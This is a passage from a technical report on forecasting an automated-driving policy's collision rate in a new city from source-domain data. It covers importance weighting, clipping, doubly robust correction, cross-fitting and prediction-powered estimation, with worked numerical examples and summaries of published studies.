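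Any classifier that outputs probabilities works, including logistic regression, a random forest or a neural network. But the probabilities must be accurate, which is harder than getting most labels right. With equal sample sizes, a probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, and 0.99 gives 99. A classifier that has memorised its training scenarios is worse still, because it assigns every source scenario a probability near zero, so the operator should compute weights only for scenarios that the classifier did not train on.

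The classifier's accuracy also measures how different the domains are. Lu and colleagues prove that with balanced classes, the best possible accuracy is $\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV})$, where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any set of scenarios. In the worked example TV is 0.30, so a classifier that uses only the scenario type can be right at most 65 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues measured a similar accuracy between regions, 66.5 percent.

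However, accuracy is a poor guide to how large the weights are. A scenario type that rises from 0.01 percent of the source to 1 percent of the target adds only about half a percentage point to the best achievable accuracy, but its weight is 100.

### Choosing the scenario description

All these methods depend on what the operator includes in $x$. As the left-turn example showed, a description that is too coarse leaves out causes of collisions, while a more detailed one makes the overlap condition harder to satisfy.

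Small differences in many features are enough to make the weights very uneven. Suppose the description consists of independent yes-or-no features, each present in 50 percent of source scenarios and 60 percent of target scenarios. The average squared weight is about 1.5 with ten such features and about 50 with a hundred. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) makes this point for causal inference. In several of the cases it analyses, the weights can stay bounded as features are added only if the average difference between the two groups' feature means approaches zero. For driving, this would require two cities to be nearly alike in most respects.

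Compressing the description helps only if it keeps the features that affect collisions. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method* uses singular value decomposition, which replaces the original parameters with a few combinations that account for most of the variation. A rare feature, such as an oncoming driver running a red light, accounts for little of the variation but may still cause many of the collisions. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) similarly objects that a published metric for choosing the number of parameters ignores how dropping a parameter changes the outcomes of simulated tests.

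#### Weighting on user-defined slices

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) lets the user choose how to describe each example by writing slicing functions, which are short rules that each return yes or no. The method estimates the weights using only these results. For driving, a rule might check whether another vehicle changes lane within 20 metres of the test vehicle.

Mandoline separates properties by whether they change between the domains and whether they affect the outcome. Weighting only has to account for properties that do both. A property that does both but has no slicing function, like traffic speed in the left-turn example, biases the estimate, and more data doesn't reduce that bias.

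Chen and colleagues bound this bias, but their bound is too loose for collisions. In the left-turn example, the bound is 0.1, while the actual bias is 0.0012. The bound is loose because it allows for outcomes anywhere between 0 and 1, but collision probabilities are all close to 0.

Rules can also be wrong. Mandoline lets the user state how often each rule is right, then fits a version of KLIEP that accounts for those error rates. It learns the weights on half of the source data and applies them to the other half. An operator with only 20 recorded collisions would want to swap the halves and average the two results, so as not to discard half of them.

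In the tests, the quantity to predict was the accuracy of image and text classifiers on the target. The table gives the average prediction error in percentage points. CelebA is a set of face photographs, and blurry images made up 1 percent of the source and 30 percent of the target. CivilComments is a set of online comments, and the mix of identity groups they mention differed between source and target. The last two rows cover eight models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, tested on a more varied collection of texts.

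| Test | Unweighted | Classifier odds | Kernel mean matching | Least squares | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (larger of two models) | 1.74 | 0.53 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| CivilComments | 1.62 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs, three classes | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Sentence pairs, two classes | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

In the CelebA test, a single rule for blurriness removed about nine tenths of the error, while kernel mean matching and least squares on the full image features removed none. In the last row, every method that weighted on full features did worse than no weighting. Classifier odds were best on CivilComments, so user-defined slices aren't always best.

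Poorly chosen rules can leave large errors in the estimate. In a further test, the target consisted almost entirely of a sentence pattern that was rare in the source, and using one rule for that pattern gave an error of 16.9 points. Adding rules for negation, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points. When Chen and colleagues also added the output of a source-versus-target classifier as a slice, the error fell to 0.6 points.

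Collisions are rarer than any of these outcomes. Even Mandoline's CelebA error of 0.16 percentage points, which is small for an accuracy near 96 percent, is nearly as large as the example's source collision rate of 0.20 percent.

### Clipping large weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a threshold $B$ with $B$. *Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019), which traces the technique to a 2008 paper by Ionides, describes the usual effect as lower variance at the price of more bias. For the plain estimator with otherwise correct weights, the bias is

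$$-\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(w(x)-B,\,0)\;m_P(x)\big],$$

which is never positive because a collision count can't be negative. Clipping can therefore only lower such a forecast, and it lowers it most when the scenario types that become more common in the target are also the dangerous ones.

The table shows how much this matters in the worked example. Its figures are for the plain estimator, with the measured collision rates taken as the true ones. The root-mean-square error combines bias and standard error.

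| Largest weight allowed | Expected forecast | Standard error, 10,000 scenarios | Root-mean-square error, 10,000 scenarios | Root-mean-square error, 1,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (no clipping) | 0.00545 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0043 |
| 3 | 0.00445 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 0.0035 |
| 2 | 0.00345 | 0.0008 | 0.0022 | 0.0032 |
| 1 | 0.00185 | 0.0004 | 0.0036 | 0.0038 |

A threshold of 2 gives the smallest error of the four with 1,000 source scenarios, but not clipping is best with 10,000. The two give equal error at about 3,000 scenarios. More data reduces the variance but not the bias, so the threshold should rise with the sample size. *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data* (2019) reaches the same conclusion.

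In that paper, "clipping" means the harsher step of dropping every observation whose weight exceeds the threshold. In the example, dropping observations with weights above 2 would remove all the left turns and give a forecast of 0.00145, lower than the source rate that the weights were supposed to correct.

In simulations with 500 samples, *Importance sampling with transformed weights* (2017) found that clipping more than about the ten largest weights did not reduce variance further but kept increasing the bias. An outcome model can recover some of what clipping removes. Without one, an operator should at least compute the forecast at several clipping thresholds. If the forecast keeps rising with the threshold, it depends heavily on a few scenarios with large weights.

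### A learned description tested on road data

Lu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, combine several of these techniques to fairly compare software versions that have driven in different conditions.

A neural network first compresses each recording into 64 numbers, called its embedding. The network receives the road layout and the motion of the test vehicle and surrounding road users. During training, it reconstructs the scenario from the embedding and predicts quantities such as time to collision. The training data for the main experiment covered one month of driving under several software versions. The full cut-in dataset has about 177,000 segments of 10 to 15 seconds.

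The method then uses a classifier to distinguish source embeddings from target embeddings. If a cautious lower estimate of the classifier's accuracy is below 51 percent, the method makes no correction, because the difference is too close to noise. It also makes no correction above about 60 percent, because the domains then differ almost everywhere and it can't isolate particular regions.

Between those limits, the method looks for the regions of the embedding space that differ. For each scenario it finds the nearest neighbours in a balanced pool and tests whether source and target are represented equally, with a correction for making many such tests. It excludes neighbourhoods where one domain is almost absent, since they offer no reliable ratio. The remaining ones become non-overlapping regions $R_k$, and the weights are

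$$\hat w(z)=\begin{cases}\min(\hat q_k/\hat p_k,\;B) & \text{if the embedding } z \text{ lies in } R_k,\\ 1 & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

The classifier helps to find the regions, and the weights within them are clipped ratios of counts. Elsewhere the weights stay at 1, which avoids adding variance where the domains seem to agree but leaves any difference that the tests miss uncorrected. The forecast is the self-normalised average with these weights.

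#### When weighting should beat the unweighted average

The earlier condition, that the squared gap between the two domains' rates must exceed the variance that weighting adds, assumes the true weights and the true regions. Estimating the weights adds further error. For a yes-or-no outcome, Lu and colleagues bound this error by twice the total absolute error in the weights, divided by the total estimated weight. If the weights are off by 0.01 on average, the bound is about 0.02, which is ten times the collision rate in the example's source domain, so it gives almost no assurance for rare events.

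#### Results

The first experiment used synthetic data with 20,000 points per distribution. The target was the source plus a 10 percent admixture concentrated in one place, and the outcome was whether a point exceeded 1.5. The true rate in the target was 0.4097. The unweighted estimate was 0.3466 and the weighted estimate was 0.3915, so weighting reduced the error by 71 percent.

The road tests measured discomfort instead of collisions. A scenario counted as uncomfortable if DiDi's proprietary score, which is based on the motion of the test vehicle and the vehicles around it, passed a threshold. This happened in about 6 percent of cut-ins and 1.1 percent of all scenarios.

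For cut-ins, Lu and colleagues used one week as the source and forecast the event rates of two others, with relative errors of 0.96 and 0.50 percent. There was little to correct, since the raw rates in their cross-week comparison were 6.24 and 6.08 percent, and an unweighted forecast would have had a relative error of less than 3 percent. The method found plausible regions, with more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that made the test vehicle slow down.

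The result is sensitive to the embedding. When the embedding had 128 numbers instead of 64, or when training included an added penalty, the method found no regions that differed and so corrected nothing. With 10 numbers, it found quite different regions than with 64, but the forecast error was about 0.0015 in both cases. That is close to the raw gap of 0.0016 in the cross-week comparison, although the two figures may not come from the same pair of weeks.

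The broadest test covered 13 scenario categories on three consecutive days, with about 90,000 scenarios a day and the same software version throughout. The first day was the source.

| Target day | Unweighted forecast | Observed event rate | Weighted forecast | Unweighted error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 0.011001 | 0.011485 | 0.011412 | 4.21% | 0.63% |
| Day 3 | 0.011001 | 0.011764 | 0.011650 | 6.49% | 0.97% |

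Weighting removed about 85 percent of the error on both days, which is more than expected given the sampling noise. If scenarios are independent, each day's event rate has a standard error of about 3 percent of its value. The raw gaps between the days are then only 1.0 and 1.5 standard errors, and even a prediction made with perfect weights would typically differ from the observed rate by several percent.

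Luck is one explanation. Another is that the embedding contains information about the discomfort score, because the score depends on how the test vehicle moved and the network receives that same motion, including acceleration. If hard braking was more common on day 2, the embeddings from day 2 would reflect it, and the weights would favour source scenarios with hard braking. An operator whose policy has never driven in the target domain has no recordings of it driving there, so a forecast for a new city would probably have larger errors than these.

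The only baseline was the unweighted average. Since DiDi's software already labels the 13 categories, weighting by category counts would have shown whether the embedding adds anything.

Lu and colleagues give no weighted forecast for a different region, where their classifier's accuracy was above their limit of about 60 percent. Classifier accuracy in the three-type example is 65 percent, also above the limit, but the weights there are never more than 4 and are easy to estimate by counting. The limit comes from the search for local differences, so an operator moving to another city could still compute weights from categories or from classifier odds across the whole description, though the study did not try this.

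## What a correction term adds and what it cannot repair

A reweighted forecast can miss the target's collision rate because the operator estimated the weights badly, because the policy collides at a different rate in the new city than in the source domain in scenarios with the same description, or because the city contains scenarios that the source record lacks. A correction term can fix one of these errors but not the others, so it helps to write down each error separately.

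### Four parts of the target rate

Let $S$ be the set of scenarios that can occur in the source and $N$ the set of target scenarios that cannot. Within $S$, let $w$ be the true weight and $\hat w$ the weight that the operator uses. Then

$$R_Q=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P[\hat w\,Y]}_{\text{weighted source estimate}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P[(w-\hat w)\,Y]}_{\text{weight error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\mathbf 1_S\,(m_Q-m_P)]}_{\text{changed outcomes}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\mathbf 1_N\,m_Q]}_{\text{absent scenarios}}.$$

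To derive this, we split the target average into $S$ and $N$. Within $S$, we write $m_Q$ as $m_P + (m_Q - m_P)$ and use the true weights to turn the average of $m_P$ into a source average. We then write $w$ as $\hat w + (w - \hat w)$. No step requires overlap or conditional invariance, but if both hold, the last two parts are zero.

Suppose everything goes wrong at once. In the target, 2 percent of scenarios are tram crossings, which never occur in the source and replace some of the car-following in the earlier example. The policy collides in 5 percent of these tram crossings. It also collides in 3 percent of left turns in the target, compared with 2 percent in the source. The operator has clipped the weights at 3.

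| Part | Calculation | Collisions per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted source estimate | 0.48 × 0.0005 + 0.30 × 0.0040 + 3 × 0.05 × 0.0200 | 0.00444 |
| Weight error | (4 − 3) × 0.05 × 0.0200 | 0.00100 |
| Changed outcomes | 0.20 × (0.0300 − 0.0200) | 0.00200 |
| Absent scenarios | 0.02 × 0.0500 | 0.00100 |
| Target rate | | 0.00844 |

The forecast of 0.00444 misses nearly half of the target rate, and better weights would recover only a quarter of what is missing.

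The same formula applies to the self-normalised estimator if $\hat w$ denotes the weights divided by their source average. With exact weights, that average is 0.98 here, because 2 percent of the target lies outside the source. Dividing by 0.98 amounts to assuming that tram crossings are as dangerous as the average shared scenario, but at the source collision rates they are nine times as dangerous.

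Which parts of the error a correction can repair depends on the data it uses. The weight error depends on source outcomes and the two mixes of scenarios, all of which the operator can record without driving the policy in the target. The errors from changed outcomes and absent scenarios depend on $m_Q$, which the operator can learn only from target outcomes. Suppose two cities produce identical scenario recordings, but the policy collides in 2 percent of left turns in one city and 3 percent in the other. Any correction computed from source outcomes and these recordings is the same for both cities, so it must be wrong for at least one.

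Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) make this point about prediction errors in general in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*. They note that when outcomes are recorded in a source population but not in the target population, the target's error rate cannot be estimated without further assumptions. They therefore assume conditional invariance, in the stronger form that covers the whole distribution of outcomes. Their example is a classifier that judges whether a car faces left or right in photographs from two cities. The assumption is easy to accept there because the answer is visible in the picture. But a collision also depends on what other drivers do after the scenario begins, which the description $x$ leaves out.

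Lu and colleagues' bound covers only the error in the estimated weights, since they too assume that the last two parts are zero.

### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator corrects for weight error. It starts from an outcome model $\hat m(x)$, fitted to source results, and averages the model's predictions over the target scenarios. If overlap and conditional invariance hold, this average falls short of the target rate by

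$$\mathbb{E}_Q[m_P(x)-\hat m(x)].$$

The operator has no target outcomes with which to measure this shortfall, but the reweighting identity turns it into a source average:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[m_P(x)-\hat m(x)]=\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x)\,(Y-\hat m(x))\big].$$

The operator knows $Y-\hat m(x)$, called the residual, for every source scenario. Adding the weighted average of the residuals gives the estimator:

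$$\hat R_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n_Q}\sum_{j=1}^{n_Q}\hat m(x_j)+\frac{1}{n_P}\sum_{i=1}^{n_P}\hat w(x_i)\,\big(Y_i-\hat m(x_i)\big),$$

where $j$ runs over the target scenarios and $i$ over the source scenarios. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) uses the same construction for off-policy evaluation, with weights on actions instead of scenarios, and traces similar ideas back to work published in 1976.

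Suppose the outcome model is right about car-following and cut-ins but predicts a collision rate of 0.015 for left turns, when the source rate is 0.020. With the original three scenario types, its average over the target is

$$0.50\times0.0005+0.30\times0.0040+0.20\times0.0150=0.00445.$$

The model predicts 7.5 collisions in the 500 source left turns, but the record contains 10. Each left turn has a weight of 4, so the 2.5 extra collisions count as 10. Dividing by 10,000 scenarios gives a correction of 0.00100. The corrected estimate is 0.00545, which is the correct rate if left turns are no more dangerous in the target than in the source.

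#### The bias is a product of two errors

To find the bias, treat $\hat w$ and $\hat m$ as fixed functions and take the expected value of the estimator. Under overlap and conditional invariance, subtracting the target rate leaves

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\hat R_{\text{DR}}]-R_Q
&=\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat m-m_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\hat w\,(\hat m-m_P)]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-\hat w)\,(\hat m-m_P)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

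The estimator's bias is the weight error times the outcome-model error, averaged over the source domain. It is zero if either the weights or the outcome model is right everywhere, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. It is also zero if the weights are wrong only for scenarios where the outcome model is right.

The table shows how the estimators compare when the errors affect only left turns. The correct left-turn weight is 4, the source collision rate for left turns is 0.020, and the correct forecast is 0.00545.

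| Left-turn weight used | Left-turn rate in the model | Weighting alone | Outcome model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.00545 | 0.00445 | 0.00545 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.00445 | 0.00545 | 0.00545 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.00445 | 0.00445 | 0.00520 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.01145 | 0.00445 | 0.00695 |

In the third row, the weight and the model's rate are each a quarter too low. Using either one alone gives an error of 0.00100, but the doubly robust estimate's error is a quarter of that. The outcome model recovers three quarters of what clipping the weights at 3 removed, even though its rate is too low.

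In the last row, the correction makes the outcome model's forecast worse. When only one scenario type has errors, the doubly robust estimate is more accurate than the outcome model alone if the weight is less than twice its true value. It is more accurate than weighting alone if the outcome model's predicted collision rate is less than twice the true rate. Models of rare events can easily predict more than twice the true rate. For example, developers often train a collision classifier on a sample with extra collisions, and unless they rescale its output, its predicted probabilities will be many times too high.

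*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* notes that each component is rarely accurate in practice, so how the estimator behaves when both are somewhat wrong matters more than the guarantee. For driving, the two errors are likely to occur in the same scenarios. The operator has little data for estimating the weight of a scenario type that is rare in the source, and even less for estimating its collision rate. If that type is common in the target, its true weight is also large, so the error can be large.

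#### Variants of the correction

*From Cumulative Weights to Marginal Density Ratios* (2026), an epidemiology paper, uses a version of the correction term that divides the weighted residuals by the total weight instead of the number of observations. The weights then need to be right only up to a common factor, as with the self-normalised estimator. The paper also limits the final estimate to between 0 and 1, because the correction can push it outside that range.

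The corrected forecast can be negative when collisions are rare. If the source record contained no collisions, every residual would be minus the model's prediction, and the correction would cancel almost all of the model's target average. Sampling error could then easily push the total below zero. Replacing a negative forecast with zero removes the impossible value, but the operator would still be forecasting that the policy never collides.

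In the same paper, the doubly robust estimator uses an outcome model fitted by unweighted regression. If an operator instead fitted a logistic regression with an intercept, using the same weights and scenarios as the correction, the weighted residuals would sum to exactly zero. The correction would then be zero whether or not the model was accurate, and the doubly robust estimate would equal the model's average prediction over the target.

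#### Little effect on the standard error

An outcome model can reduce random error as well as bias, but it barely does so for collisions. With correct weights and a correct model, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n_P}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[w^2\,m_P(1-m_P)\big]+\frac{1}{n_Q}\,\mathrm{Var}_Q(m_P)$$

when $Y$ is 0 or 1. In the example, the expectation on the left is 0.0182, compared with 0.0185 for plain weighting. The standard error stays at about 0.0014 with 10,000 source scenarios, whether or not the operator adds the model. Even a perfect model predicts only a 2 percent chance of collision for a left turn, so when one occurs the residual is 0.98, almost as large as the outcome itself.

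The estimator therefore still depends on the ten left-turn collisions in the source. An outcome model alone can have a smaller standard error, because it can learn about left turns from similar scenarios, but then nothing corrects its mistakes.

### Cross-fitting

The bias formula requires the operator to fit the weights and the outcome model on scenarios not used in the correction. Otherwise the residuals will be too small. In the extreme case, a model that has memorised its training data predicts 1 for each of the 20 recorded collisions and 0 for every other training scenario. Every residual is then zero, so the correction is zero too, however badly the model performs on new scenarios.

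Setting aside a separate dataset would solve this but waste scarce collisions. Cross-fitting uses all the data for both purposes. Qiu and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Split the source and target recordings at random into several groups, called folds. Five and ten are common choices.
2. For each fold, fit the weights and the outcome model on all the other folds.
3. Compute the doubly robust estimate on the fold itself.
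4. Average the estimates from all the folds, in proportion to their size.

With 20 collisions and five folds, each outcome model is trained on about 16 collisions, and each fold's correction uses about four. With so few collisions, the result can depend on how they are split. About half of all random five-way splits would leave at least one fold without any of the ten left-turn collisions, so the operator should spread collisions evenly across folds or average the result over several splits. The operator should also keep scenarios from the same drive in the same fold, because consecutive stretches of road share traffic and weather, and a model trained on one stretch already has some information about the next.

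Qiu and colleagues show that the bias, which is a product of the weight error and the outcome-model error, shrinks faster than the standard error if each of those two errors shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The standard error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, so with a hundred times more data it falls to a tenth, while the weight error and the outcome-model error each have to fall only to slightly less than a third. One of them can shrink more slowly if the other shrinks fast enough. The theory also assumes that the weights have an upper limit.

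Double robustness protects the estimate but not its confidence interval. Qiu and colleagues point out that if one component stays wrong no matter how much data there is, the estimate still approaches the right value, but its errors generally no longer follow the normal distribution that the usual interval assumes. An operator who trusts the outcome model and uses crude weights may therefore get a reasonable forecast with an interval that is too narrow.

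### A change in outcomes that the correction cannot detect

Suppose now that the policy collides in 3 percent of left turns in the target because of something the description omits, such as faster oncoming traffic. The true target rate is

$$0.50\times0.0005+0.30\times0.0040+0.20\times0.0300=0.00745.$$

The doubly robust estimate remains 0.00545. The target scenarios have the same descriptions as before, so the model's average over them is still 0.00445. The source outcomes have not changed, so the correction is still 0.00100. The correction removes the outcome model's error on the source but leaves the whole gap of 0.00200 between the source and the target.

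Weighting alone also gives 0.00545, as does an outcome model that is exactly right about the source. All three methods rely on conditional invariance and fail when it does not hold, so their agreement does not show that the estimate is right. More source data would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct the error in the estimate.

The correction can make a good forecast worse. Suppose the outcome model predicts 0.030 for left turns, perhaps because engineers adjusted it for faster traffic. Its average prediction over the target domain is then 0.00745, which is correct. But in the source domain the model predicts 15 left-turn collisions and the record contains 10, so the correction is −0.00200 and the total returns to 0.00545.

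Without either assumption, the bias of the doubly robust estimator is

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-\hat w)(\hat m-m_P)\big]-\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\mathbf 1_S(m_Q-m_P)\big]+\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\mathbf 1_N(\hat m-m_Q)\big].$$

The estimator entirely omits the middle term, the changed outcomes. The last term concerns scenarios absent from the source. Weighting alone leaves them out. The outcome model does make a prediction for them, but there are no source residuals to check it against. If the model gave tram crossings a collision rate of 0.01 instead of the true 0.05, the forecast would be 0.0008 too low, and the correction term would not change.

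Estimating these two terms requires outcomes from the target domain, and bounding them requires assumptions about how much outcomes can change and how dangerous unseen scenarios can be. Describing scenarios in more detail can also turn some of the changes in outcomes into changes in the scenario mix, which weighting can correct for, as in the earlier example of fast and slow traffic.

### Corrections learned from earlier domain pairs

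An operator that has already expanded into several cities can also derive a correction from its past forecasts. For each earlier city, it can compare the forecast made before launch with the collision rate observed afterwards. If the forecasts were usually too low, it can add the average gap to its forecast for the next city.

Unlike the doubly robust correction, this one can correct for all the errors in the four-part formula, because the earlier gaps are calculated from outcomes in target domains. But those outcomes come from other targets, so the method assumes that the new gap will resemble the old ones instead of assuming conditional invariance.

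Suppose the gaps between forecasts and true rates vary between city pairs with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the operator has observed $J$ of them. Apart from the new forecast's own sampling error, the expected squared errors are

$$\mu^2+\sigma^2\ \text{(no correction)},\qquad \sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{J}\ \text{(average gap added)}.$$

Adding the average gap from $J$ earlier launches reduces the expected error only if $J>\sigma^2/\mu^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap across all cities. If three earlier launches had gaps of 0.0030, 0.0010 and −0.0010, their mean would be 0.0010 and their standard deviation 0.0020. Even if these figures were exactly right for all cities, the operator would need more than four earlier launches for the correction to help, and with three it would be slightly better off without it.

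In the example, the corrected forecast would be 0.00645. The correction halves the error if the target's left-turn rate is 0.030, but introduces an error of 0.00100 if the rate is 0.020, where the uncorrected forecast had none.

The observed gaps also contain sampling error. If each earlier forecast had a standard error of 0.0014, and each city's collision rate came from 10,000 scenarios at a rate of about 0.005, chance alone would give the gaps a standard deviation of about 0.0016. Noise could then account for much of the variation among the three gaps, and for their mean.

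A single average gap also doesn't account for the scenario mix. An increase of 0.010 in the left-turn collision rate adds 0.0020 to the overall rate in a city where left turns make up 20 percent of scenarios, but only 0.0005 where they make up 5 percent. Learning a separate gap for each scenario type would account for this, but each estimate would be based on fewer collisions. The gaps may also change with the software. If an update fixes the policy's trouble with fast oncoming traffic, a correction learned before the update will make the next forecast too high.

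A related assumption is used in road-safety research. Li and Li (2019), in *Double-Robust Estimation in Difference-in-Differences with an Application to Traffic Safety Evaluation*, estimated the effect of rumble strips on crashes in Pennsylvania and found them marginally effective. Difference-in-differences compares the change in crashes on roads that received the strips with the change on roads that did not. The two groups may start with different crash rates, as long as the gap between them would have stayed the same without the strips. That assumption concerns the same roads over time. Correcting a forecast for a new city requires assuming that a gap found between one pair of places also holds between a different pair, which is harder to justify.

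#### Evidence on whether gaps resemble one another

Two studies of driving policies in simulation give some reason to doubt the assumption, but the evidence is indirect. Both studies changed the data a policy was trained on, whereas the source domain in a collision forecast is where the operator tested the policy.

*TerraZero* (2026) compares five policies, each trained on a different dataset or simulator and run on five targets without further training. Safety scores depended mainly on the target and little on the training data. Averaged over the targets, the five policies' scores ranged only from 0.722 to 0.740, and no policy was consistently better on the dataset it was trained on.

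If that holds for collision rates, the gap observed when a policy moves to one city mostly reflects that city's difficulty and is of little use for predicting the gap in another. A different policy's results in the new city would be more informative than the same policy's results elsewhere. However, *TerraZero* does not reweight its scores for the scenario mix, and weighting would probably remove part of the difference between targets. The value of a learned correction depends on how much the gaps vary after weighting.

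*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) trained policies on recordings from Waymo or from nuPlan, another driving dataset, and tested each on the other dataset. Performance generally fell, but by different amounts in the two directions. With two of the training methods, policies trained on Waymo data did better on nuPlan than policies trained on nuPlan data. The paper suggests that the Waymo data are more diverse.

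This counts against predicting the gap from how different two domains look. Total variation distance, like the accuracy of a balanced classifier, is the same whichever domain comes first. A correction that depends only on such a distance would therefore be identical in both directions, and the operator could not use it to decide whether to raise or lower the forecast. One pair of datasets is weak evidence of how common such asymmetry is, but even with perfect measurement, the change in outcomes for a given scenario type reverses sign when source and target are swapped.

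### Corrections in driving studies

No published driving study appears to add an explicit correction to an importance-weighted collision rate and then check the result in a domain where the policy had not driven. Evidence is therefore lacking on how well the doubly robust estimator works for this purpose.

Related work is scarce too. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang and colleagues know of no counterpart to their diagnostic tests for evaluating a driving policy across domains. They say that research on domain shift mostly tries to train policies that cope with it, not to assess how a given policy will behave in the target domain, and that safety cases for deployment still rely on miles driven there.

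The closest study, Xu, Zou and Sun's *Accelerated testing for automated vehicles safety evaluation in cut-in scenarios* (2018), adds a correction to a conflict rate. They extracted 32,104 cut-ins from over 500,000 kilometres of ordinary driving in Shanghai and fitted one distribution to the reciprocal of the distance between the vehicles and another to the reciprocal of the time to collision. They then simulated an automated vehicle in a more dangerous mix of cut-ins and reweighted the results to match the fitted distributions. They counted a conflict when the automated vehicle entered a set zone around the one cutting in.

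The fitted distributions did not quite match the recorded cut-ins, so the weighted conflict rate was off as well. Xu and colleagues subtracted a correction

$$\tau=k_1\,(\mu_{R1}-\mu_{R0})+k_2\,(\mu_{T1}-\mu_{T0}),$$

where $\mu_{R1}$ and $\mu_{R0}$ are the fitted and recorded means of the reciprocal distance, and $\mu_{T1}$ and $\mu_{T0}$ are those of the reciprocal time to collision. They chose $k_1$ and $k_2$ by calibrating against a subset of the Shanghai data, and report that the correction made the result 23 percent more accurate.

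This corrects weight error in the four-part formula. The simulated cut-ins, the fitted distributions and the conflict rate used for calibration all came from Shanghai, so the study did not test whether the correction works anywhere else. An operator could compute the differences in means for a new city from recorded cut-ins, but it would have to reuse $k_1$ and $k_2$ from Shanghai. Those values would be valid only if the conflict rate responded to fitting errors in the same way in both cities.

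Other corrections in driving simulation reduce random error but do not change bias. In *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) simulated an automated vehicle in the right lane and a second vehicle behind a slower one in the left lane. The second vehicle might cut in ahead of the automated one. They estimated the crash rate using a control variate, a quantity $h(x)$ that varies with the result and has a known average $\theta$. The estimator averages $f(x)-h(x)+\theta$ instead of the weighted result $f(x)$. Subtracting $h(x)$ cancels some of the random variation, and adding $\theta$ restores the average.

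The doubly robust estimator has the same form, with the weighted prediction $\hat w\hat m$ as $h$ and the model's target average as $\theta$. In the simulation, the tester can calculate $\theta$ because they design the distribution of scenarios, whereas an operator has to estimate it from target recordings. If the weights are wrong, the subtracted and added terms no longer cancel on average, and the difference between them corrects the weight error.

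A full scenario in this simulation has more than 1,400 dimensions, which would require an unmanageable number of control variates. The method therefore builds them only from the few moments when another vehicle's action is critical, groups the simulated drives by the number of such moments, and fits the coefficients by regression within each group. It needed about a tenth as many simulated drives as the same importance sampling without control variates. The estimate is exactly unbiased only if the coefficients do not depend on the sample, a problem that cross-fitting solves. The paper instead fits them on the same sample and describes the resulting bias as ordinarily negligible. That claim is more plausible for a regression with few coefficients than for a neural network that can memorise collisions.

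The resulting crash rate applies only to the modelled traffic, which here came from recordings in Michigan. O'Kelly and colleagues' simulated drives have the same limitation.

Road-safety researchers have used doubly robust estimation on real collisions. *Quantifying the causal effect of speed cameras on road traffic collisions* (Graham, Naik and colleagues, 2017) combines a model of which sites receive cameras with a model of collisions to estimate what would have happened at the camera sites without cameras. This is mathematically similar to forecasting for an untested city, because both use one group's outcomes to estimate another's. But the researchers were estimating the effect of adding cameras, while an operator wants the collision rate of an unchanged policy.

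A researcher could test the doubly robust estimator directly on Lu and colleagues' road data, at least for uncomfortable driving. When Lu and colleagues sorted cut-ins into 27 clusters by embedding, the share of uncomfortable scenarios had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points across clusters, so even a table of cluster averages would serve as an outcome model. Because the discomfort score is computed on board for every scenario, the researcher could hide one region's scores, forecast its rate of uncomfortable scenarios with and without the correction, and compare both forecasts with the recorded rate.

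## Corrections from simulation and a few target-domain tests

Only outcomes from the target domain can show whether collision rates have changed there or how dangerous scenario types absent from the source are. An operator with a few such outcomes can use them to correct a much larger set of easily obtained predictions from a simulator, an outcome model fitted to source results, or both.

The operator can use these methods to estimate the collision rate in a domain only after lightly testing the policy there, so it must decide on the first drives without such an estimate.

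### Prediction-powered estimation

Let $f(x)$ be the predicted outcome of a target scenario. The target rate is the average prediction plus the average error:

$$R_Q=\mathbb{E}_Q[f(x)]+\mathbb{E}_Q[Y-f(x)].$$

Only the second average requires driving. The operator computes predictions for $N$ target scenarios, tests the policy in $n$ others, and replaces each average with its sample version:

$$\hat R_{\text{PP}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(x_i)\big).$$

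Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robot arms and calls the second average the rectifier. If a simulator predicts 0.002 too few collisions per scenario, the rectifier is 0.002 on average, and adding it corrects the shortfall.

The estimator is unbiased no matter how poor the predictions are, as long as both sets of scenarios are drawn at random from the target domain and the operator fitted $f$ without using the $n$ test outcomes. Unlike the doubly robust estimator, it computes its residuals on target-domain tests, so it requires neither overlap nor conditional invariance.

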